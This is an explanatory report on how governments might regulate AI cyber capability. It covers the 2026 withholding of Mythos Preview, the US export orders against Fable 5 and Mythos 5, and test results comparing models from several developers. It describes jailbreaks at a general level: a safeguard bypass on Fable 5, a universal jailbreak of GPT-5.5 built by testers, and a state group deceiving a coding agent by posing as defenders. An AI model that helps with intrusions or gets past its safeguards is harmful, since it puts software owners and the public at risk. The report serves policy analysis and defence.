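# Regulatory thresholds for AI cyber capability when several developers have it

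## Dual-use cyber capability and the kinds of regulatory trigger

A regulatory trigger is the fact that makes a legal duty or restriction apply to a product or to the company behind it. For hazardous chemicals, the trigger is often a quantity, so a site that stores more than a set number of tonnes comes under extra rules. Artificial intelligence (AI) has no agreed equivalent. Governments have tried naming particular models, measuring the computation used to train them, testing what they can do, and estimating the harm they might cause.

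Computer security has made the choice urgent. Frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can now find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, and carry out multi-step network break-ins. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic withheld one such model from the public because of these skills, and in June the US government restricted two Anthropic models by name. Rival developers had models at or near the same level, some of which anyone could download. A rule that suits one model may work badly once several developers have the same capability, partly because "cyber capability" covers at least three different abilities.

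### Finding, exploiting, intruding

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the owner never meant to allow. Finding one is largely a matter of careful reading. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic used the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to find vulnerabilities. They put the model in a sealed-off container with a program and its source code, and gave it a paragraph essentially asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report. About a thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000. They produced several dozen findings in addition to a 27-year-old flaw that would let a remote attacker crash the machine.

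An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. Writing one is a separate task from finding the flaw, and many flaws never yield one. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, which the Anthropic team thought would be hard to turn into a working attack. In FreeBSD, another operating system, it found a 17-year-old flaw and, with no human help, wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of an affected server. An attack often needs more than one flaw. Linux, for instance, places the core of the system at a random position in memory, so an attacker who can write to memory needs a different flaw to learn where to write. Mythos Preview built attacks on Linux that chained two, three and sometimes four flaws.

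Anthropic's models became good at finding flaws before they became good at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, was already good at finding flaws, but it turned the ones it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and concluded that the jump in exploit development was clear but the jump in finding flaws was doubtful. Companies with early access did report far more vulnerabilities than before, but they were probably also spending far more on the search. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries in the world, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. A rule for any model "able to find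 vulnerabilities" would therefore cover a good many older models, while a rule about reliable exploit writing would have covered very few in April 2026.

A whole intrusion takes longer. The attacker has to get into a network, explore it, move from machine to machine and reach whatever is worth taking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models' ability to do this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of the entire network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. But the range had no active defenders and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI declined to say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network.

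Intrusion does not always require clever exploits. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and keys, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. A model can be good at breaking into systems without being good at writing exploits, and a test of exploit writing alone would miss it.

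### One request, two uses

Security people call this capability dual-use because the same skill serves attack and defence. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example request "find vulnerabilities in my code". Suppose the code is a small open-source program that handles payments. The volunteer who maintains it pastes it into the model and makes this request so she can fix any flaws. A thief downloads the same code and makes the same request, falsely calling the code his own, which the model cannot check. Both get the same list of flaws. The two cases differ in who asked and what they do with the list, and neither fact appears in the request.

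A request for an exploit doesn't show whether the requester is an attacker, because defenders also write exploits to learn which flaws are urgent. The FreeBSD flaw could have been judged harmless, since systems usually have a protection against that type of error, and it took a working exploit to show that the protection was absent at that spot. Attackers also use tools meant for defenders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that attackers were using AI-driven frameworks designed for red teaming, or authorised practice attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

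Developers also cannot easily leave out the harmful half of the capability. Carlini and colleagues explain that Mythos Preview gained these skills through general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not because Anthropic trained it specifically for them. The same improvements made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them, so any restriction on the capability also takes something from defenders. Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends partly on whether attackers or defenders benefit more from the technology at the time. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more eventually, after a transition that "may be tumultuous". Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September 2026 that attackers can for now use AI more freely than defenders can. Both could be right, in which case a restriction might make sense for a few months but do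 harm if it stayed for years.

### What a model can do and what its users can get

Developers safeguard their models by training them to refuse certain requests, running classifiers (smaller programs that scan conversations for signs of misuse), monitoring use, and checking who users are. Because of these safeguards, a model can be capable of much more than it will do for the public.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how much responses to the same request can differ when the underlying ability is very nearly the same. The test request was for a demonstration exploit of an already published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The default GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a user in OpenAI's trusted access programme, which opens a less restricted version to vetted security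 workers, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for a smaller group of defenders, produced a workflow to do that too. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5.

Testers usually want to measure what a model can do, so they remove its safeguards. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards of two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, when it tested them on its hardest range. Both models solved the range in every completed run, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not describe performance in public use. A regulator who relies only on such a test may overestimate the danger of the public product. But looking only at the public product assumes that nobody will find a jailbreak, a way of prompting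 a model that gets past its safeguards.

That trust is possible only for closed models. The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters (the numbers that training produces, also called weights) on computers it controls. Users send requests over the internet, and the developer can filter them, ban an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and keep a copy for good. The risk from an open-weight model therefore depends almost entirely on what it can do, and a regulator can act on the developer only before release. The NCSC attributed the rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 largely to easily available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to other models.

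### Four kinds of trigger

Under the simplest trigger, an order names one model and restricts only that model. The June 2026 orders were of this kind. The regulator has to know that the model exists and have some reason to worry about it, but does not need a general theory of which models are dangerous. However, an equally capable rival is not covered until an official finds out about it and writes another order.

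A proxy trigger uses an easily counted quantity that tends to track capability, such as training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) or the developer's revenue. The regulator needs a figure from the developer's records and grounds to believe that it still tracks what models can do. According to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a note by the law firm CMS, compute is the main test under the European Union's AI Act of whether a general-purpose AI model has "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer, and California's frontier AI law also uses compute. Compute is a blunt measure because it does not distinguish a model that excels at hacking from one that excels at chemistry. The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk based on its capabilities.

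A tested-capability trigger applies to any model that passes a stated level in a test. OpenAI has written one such threshold for its own use, covering models that can write working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give real help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants. To apply such a threshold, a regulator needs access to the model, a test hard enough to tell models apart, and fixed conditions for running it. The conditions, which matter a great deal, include the harness (the software that lets a model use tools and act) and the token budget (the limit on how much text the model may process in one run). Mythos Preview was still improving on AISI's range when it reached the budget of 100 million tokens. Tests also become less useful as models approach the top score, as Mythos Preview already had on most of those that Anthropic used.

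The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses this kind of trigger. It directs officials to build a classified testing process and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and that part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence.

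The remaining option is to regulate on estimated harm. The regulator estimates how much damage a release would probably do, which requires knowing who would use the model, what those people can already do without it, how well the safeguards hold and how quickly defenders patch. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to this. According to CMS, signatories may put a model with systemic risk on the market only after finding that risk acceptable. This approach is appealing because the law ultimately aims to prevent harm, but estimates of harm are unreliable. In late September 2026, Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Two months later, the NCSC described a "marked rise" since September. It added that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, so people can still dispute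 how much of the harm to attribute to any particular model.

### The public bodies

AISI, part of the UK's science and technology department, tests models and publishes findings but does not license anything. Its nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI runs unclassified tests for national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. CAISI has also assessed open-weight models from China, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The centre has since been renamed, as the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows, but NIST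 notices about its earlier 2026 work use the name CAISI.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, handles classified testing. Under the June executive order, its director consults other officials and then decides which models count as covered. The White House finished the voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models the framework covers among the things outsiders could not tell.

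The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls, under which companies need a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. BIS can also act on a single company without first writing a rule for everyone, by sending it an "is-informed" letter saying that a specific item needs a licence.

### The withholding of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to selected defenders under a programme described in *Project Glasswing*. Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4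 million in donations to open-source security groups.

The restriction was meant to give defenders time to repair the most important systems before models with similar abilities became common. At the time of the announcement, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that the model had found. Anthropic meant the restriction to be temporary. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, the company wrote that it eventually wanted users to have models of this class at scale, once it had safeguards able to block the most dangerous outputs. It also expected others to have similar models before long. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

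All of this was Anthropic's own decision. In *After Mythos*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) praised the company's restraint but pointed out that little in existing law or policy would reliably compel another developer to do the same. Companies' own safety policies may not fill the gap. ARI gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which reached the "high" risk rating for cybersecurity under OpenAI's own framework. Critics alleged that the company released it without some of the safeguards that the rating called for. A head start also lasts only until another developer releases an equally capable model, which raises the question of what should happen then.

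## Controls that name one model: the June 2026 export orders

On 9 June 2026, two months after it withheld Mythos Preview, Anthropic released two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later the US Commerce Department put both under export control by name. The controls lasted 18 days. They are the only model-specific controls so far to have run from first order to withdrawal. At the time, other companies' models could already do at least some of what worried the officials.

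### One model in two products

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same model weights but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers that block requests for attacks, requests that could serve either attack or defence, and, to leave a margin of error, some requests that are probably harmless.

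Bypassing every safeguard on Fable 5 is roughly equivalent to having Mythos 5, but a narrow bypass of one safeguard provides much less. The June dispute was mostly about how far someone had gotten past the safeguards.

Before the launch, the US government, AISI and several private firms spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, carried by the Miami Herald, 2026).

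### Eighteen days

The trouble began with a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. They had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the model then identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to the government. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes the tense calls that followed between senior officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

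At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed an individual licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also applied inside the United States, because export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. It therefore covered a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff.

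The order applied only to foreign users, so Americans could have kept using both models. But Anthropic's sign-up process gave it no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and it had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. That night it switched both models off for everyone worldwide.

Two weeks of near-daily talks produced a second letter on 26 June. Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked. Mythos 5 came back first although it had fewer safeguards, which would make sense if officials were relying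 on the list of users. Lutnick kept the right to change that list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

On 30 June a third letter withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had also committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity.

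Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, objects that Lutnick gave no criteria for bringing it back and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

### The case for stopping the models first

Lutnick's letter of 12 June cited the risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. It did not mention the bypass. The rest of the government's case is spread across officials' comments to reporters, remarks by former White House AI adviser David Sacks, and later testimony in Congress.

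The case for the orders starts from Anthropic's own claim that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 ran on the same weights and was available worldwide behind a filter, and a company that both sides trusted had just shown that the filter could fail. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

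It was plausible that a foreign state might use an American model over the internet. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, that had used its coding agent to target roughly thirty organisations. The operators did not need to steal the model's weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how they deceived the model by presenting the work as defensive testing.

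Waiting for a full technical review also carries a risk, because an attacker who obtains a working exploit in the meantime cannot be made to give it back. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the order on this ground, arguing that the government should stop the transfer first and settle the technical merits afterwards. An is-informed letter allows this because it takes effect at once, without the public comment period that a new rule needs. One official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps a matter of weeks.

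Officials also say that they asked Anthropic to pause and that the company refused. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but through a process set by statute and grounded in technical facts. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were few, minor and already known. If one narrow bypass justified a recall, it argued, no frontier developer could release a model. The company also argued that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so it had aimed to make any jailbreak either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to monitor for any that succeeded. It had begun keeping Fable 5 customers'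 data for 30 days so that it could investigate such cases.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things, because officials were thinking of the capabilities the filter was meant to block and Anthropic of what the bypass had actually let through. A narrow bypass is some evidence that a wider one exists, so the officials had some reason to worry. But it is weak evidence when expert teams had already spent thousands of hours looking for a wider one. The argument from speed supports a pause of a few days better than it supports a licence requirement with no end date, which is what Lutnick imposed.

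### Weaker models, same outputs

Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. Three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the single exploit demonstration, including GPT-5.4 and its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced it.

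If that is right, the disputed outputs gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, even from Anthropic. The company's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available to foreigners throughout.

Anthropic ran these tests itself while trying to get its product back on sale, and its post gives no prompts, number of attempts or success rates. Its findings have some outside support. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who reviewed them and said the Amazon team had been "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". Some 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter calling Anthropic's models good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, thought them extraordinarily strong, but that judgement is about the filter and does not confirm that weaker models match the outputs.

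The tests also do not measure how capable Mythos 5 is, because an easy task cannot separate a strong model from a weak one. Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration, which shows that the demonstration was easy, but not that Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 comes close to Mythos 5 on hard exploits. Anthropic says in the same post that no other model comes close. Testing this would require running all the models on difficult targets with their safeguards off.

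The tests therefore address a narrow objection to Fable 5 fairly well but provide little information about the weights. They provide even less about why Commerce included Mythos 5, whose vetted users did not need a bypass. One possible reason, reported by Semafor, is that officials worried Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, apparently a South Korean telecoms company. That would be an objection to Anthropic's choice of customers, so improving Fable 5's classifiers would not resolve it.

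### Is a chat session an export?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), is part of the regulations that BIS administers under the Act. It lets BIS tell a company that a particular item needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries.

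These letters are an ordinary tool and usually concern particular customers. BIS sent some to the chip maker Nvidia over exports to China, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes. The June 2026 letter covered every foreign person, under a rule written for a short list of countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the diversion risk had some basis in fact, but finds no precedent for a restriction that ignores both the user's country and the intended use.

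A deeper objection is that using a model remotely may not count as an "export". Somebody in Paris who uses Fable 5 sends text to Anthropic's computers and gets text back, but the weights stay where they are. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website, that remote use of cloud software is not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under export control. Rozenshtein reads this as a sign that the House thought a new law was necessary.

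Commerce could reply that access to a model might amount to handing over the technology bit by bit, because a user who asks enough questions can train a rival on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The regulations exclude compiled programs from the deemed-export rule, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from a compiled program to something like its source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of similarly laborious extraction should make access to a model an export.

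Rozenshtein thought the legal framework plausible on its face and suggested treating certain outputs as the controlled item. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use other controlled goods, and a working exploit might qualify. But Lutnick's letter named two models without specifying any kind of output or the controlled goods that the outputs would help develop or use.

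Members of Congress also questioned whether Commerce had followed the Act's process for identifying emerging technologies, which includes interagency review and public notice. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but that BIS does not need their sign-off for an is-informed letter. His explanation concerns the regulation and does not obviously settle whether Commerce complied with the Act.

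Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued to have the order thrown out, arguing that Commerce had exceeded the statute and, as reported in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that no existing export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The suit therefore produced no ruling on the order, and Commerce remains free to try the same theory again.

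### Question 5

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The fifth begins, "Is the capability of concern unique to any specific developer or model?" They then asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, whether Commerce had evaluated all of them against the same standard, and what the results were.

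This is a good test of equal treatment because evidence can settle it. The answer depends on what "the capability of concern" was. If it was the ability to produce what Amazon's researchers had obtained, then on Anthropic's evidence, Commerce restricted one developer for a capability that its competitors were also selling or giving away.

If Commerce was instead concerned about the full ability of the unfiltered weights, it had a better reason to single out Anthropic, which claims that Mythos 5 has no equal. But the weights were just as capable on 9 June, after the government had tested Fable 5 and reportedly approved it. This concern would explain the orders only if the Amazon report had greatly changed officials' view of the filter, and the reproduction tests suggest that it should have changed their view only a little.

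The members asked for a reply by 26 June, and Kessler partly answered them at the July hearing. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and pointed to CAISI as the body in Commerce that makes such assessments. He did not say how Fable 5 or Mythos 5 compared with other developers' models. Rozenshtein had noted in June that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable cyber capabilities.

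The comparison mattered more because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put it on a national security blacklist. When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that events were proving the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, and suggests that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing the nature of the threat and the likelihood that other models shared it. The order may well have been an honest security judgement, but outsiders had no standard to check it against.

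### GPT-5.6 Sol: a request, not an order

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, on the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5. It had already shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities. At their request, it began with a limited preview for a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the group consisted of about 20 government-approved organisations.

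OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, and Fortune (2026) also contrasted it with Anthropic's position. It carried no licence requirement or threat of penalties. Since the restriction came before release, no customer lost a tool it had already built into its business. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (quoted in Kutler and Weldon, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos*).

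It is unclear how free OpenAI was to refuse. Two weeks earlier, by the officials' account, Anthropic had turned down a request to pause and had lost both its newest models by nightfall. When Kessler was asked in July how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The order against Anthropic thus affected developers that it did not name. A request is also harder to challenge than an order, because there is no legal act for a court to review.

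Like the order, the limited preview applied to specific models. Terra went into it even though OpenAI describes Terra as performing about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already available to the public. Terra's capability does not seem to explain the restriction.

### Allies on the wrong side of the line

The order applied to all foreign users alike, whether a hospital in Manchester or an intelligence unit in Moscow. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption, and President Trump refused. AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards, but the letter's wording covered it like any other foreign organisation. The British MP Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, complained that British researchers had been studying the model and British hospitals had been piloting it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points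 out that security teams in partner countries also lost access, and that when Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, only American organisations could use it. Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses which had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, usually without any claim under their contracts.

European politicians soon spoke of an American "kill switch". Christakis (2026) argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been a fair or a clumsy response to a security problem, but was not a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about the motive, since American customers lost access too. But the motive makes little difference to somebody planning the defence of a European power grid, because a provider that has cut off its customers once without warning can do so again.

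The direct harm to allied security was probably small. Most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems, which can be fixed without a frontier model, and Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the danger of depending on foreign models lies mainly in the future. The 18 days had a larger effect on plans. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve, which would move some users to models that the US government cannot cut off by letter.

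### The reach of a name

The order worked as an emergency measure. Two closed models were unavailable everywhere within hours, and Commerce did not have to define a dangerous capability or agree on a test first. In less than three weeks, Commerce had also obtained a better classifier and promises about future releases. A government with secret intelligence about one product may need a tool like this, since it cannot always publish its reasons in advance.

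But the control was all or nothing. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the government has neither a standard process for evaluating such risks nor proportionate remedies once it finds one. Anthropic repaired the classifier in about two weeks, so an order to repair it by a deadline might have produced the same fix without a recall. Officials say they asked for something close to that and were refused, which is an argument for giving the government the power to require repairs.

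Because the June letters name a model instead of stating a threshold, other developers also can't tell from them whether their next release will be restricted, or what they would have to prove to get a restriction lifted. Anthropic got its restriction lifted by satisfying the Commerce Secretary. With a published threshold, it could have tried to show that Fable 5, safeguards included, fell below the threshold. Anthropic and several partners have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, and Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical parameters for models of concern under a temporary export category, 0Y521.

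The order also could not keep the disputed outputs from the people Lutnick was worried about. In mid-June, a foreign intelligence officer could have obtained them from GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, or from Kimi K2.7 running on his own machines, which a letter to an American company would not affect. The order could deny him only the capabilities that Mythos 5 had and those models lacked, and that was useful only until another developer offered them.

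## How quickly other developers reached the same capability

Within weeks of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, OpenAI had a public model that was about as good at hacking. It took about five months for an open-weight model to match Mythos 5, at least in simulated break-ins. AISI ran the tests behind both comparisons. The tests cover some cyber skills much better than others, and a model that catches up in one skill can remain far behind in another.

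### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

AISI's shorter tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level tasks. A year later, GPT-5.5 completed 71.4% of them on average and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.4 completed 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 48.6%. The difference between the top two is within the margin of error. AISI's first report gave Mythos Preview 73%, and the drop from that score to 68.6% is larger than the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

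The longer test was The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the model has to steal login details, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. Each model got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview finished three times and GPT-5.5 twice. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best performer on the test, completed an average of 16 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview.

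Anthropic soon moved ahead again without announcing a new model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a later checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The post also reported three completions of The Last Ones by GPT-5.5 instead of two.

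These scores are weak evidence of how the models would perform against well-defended companies. The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and its builders deliberately planted a route for the attacker to find. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, and GPT-5.5 could do the same.

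Other tests rank the two models differently. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that XBOW, a company that uses AI to test software security, found Mythos Preview excellent at finding vulnerabilities but less effective at exploiting them. GPT-5.5's exploitation results were among the best XBOW had recorded. XBOW's finding about Mythos Preview seems to conflict with the 181 Firefox exploits that the model wrote for Anthropic. The difference may come from the tasks, since much of XBOW's work involves attacking live websites, whereas Anthropic's experiment involved flaws in a browser's code.

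In June, members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to one developer. The May results suggest that Anthropic had a lead in long intrusions, but Epoch AI judged Mythos 5 only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5 was therefore probably only somewhat less capable than the models that Commerce restricted.

GPT-5.5 was on general sale while Anthropic still limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. By August, four publicly released closed models had solved The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. OpenAI still had some control over what GPT-5.5 would do and for whom, but that control was imperfect. AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether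 the final version worked. A government that wanted to limit the capability therefore had more companies to deal with, though each still controlled its own model.

### Kimi K3: well behind in July

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights soon afterwards. The Decoder reported that it scored close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular general benchmarks. AISI and CAISI jointly tested its cyber skills before the weights were published and found a much larger gap.

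One of their two tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a known vulnerability and tries to achieve increasingly serious results with it. It first must reach the faulty code and crash the program. Later stages require it to read and write the program's memory at will, and then to control what the program does next. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target.

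Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model as of June, scored 24.4%. The leading American models, which the testers did not name, averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The gap was even clearer at the highest level, arbitrary code execution, which the leading American models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks and Kimi K3 never achieved.

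On the other test, The Last Ones, CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. AISI had reported the first completion by any model three months earlier.

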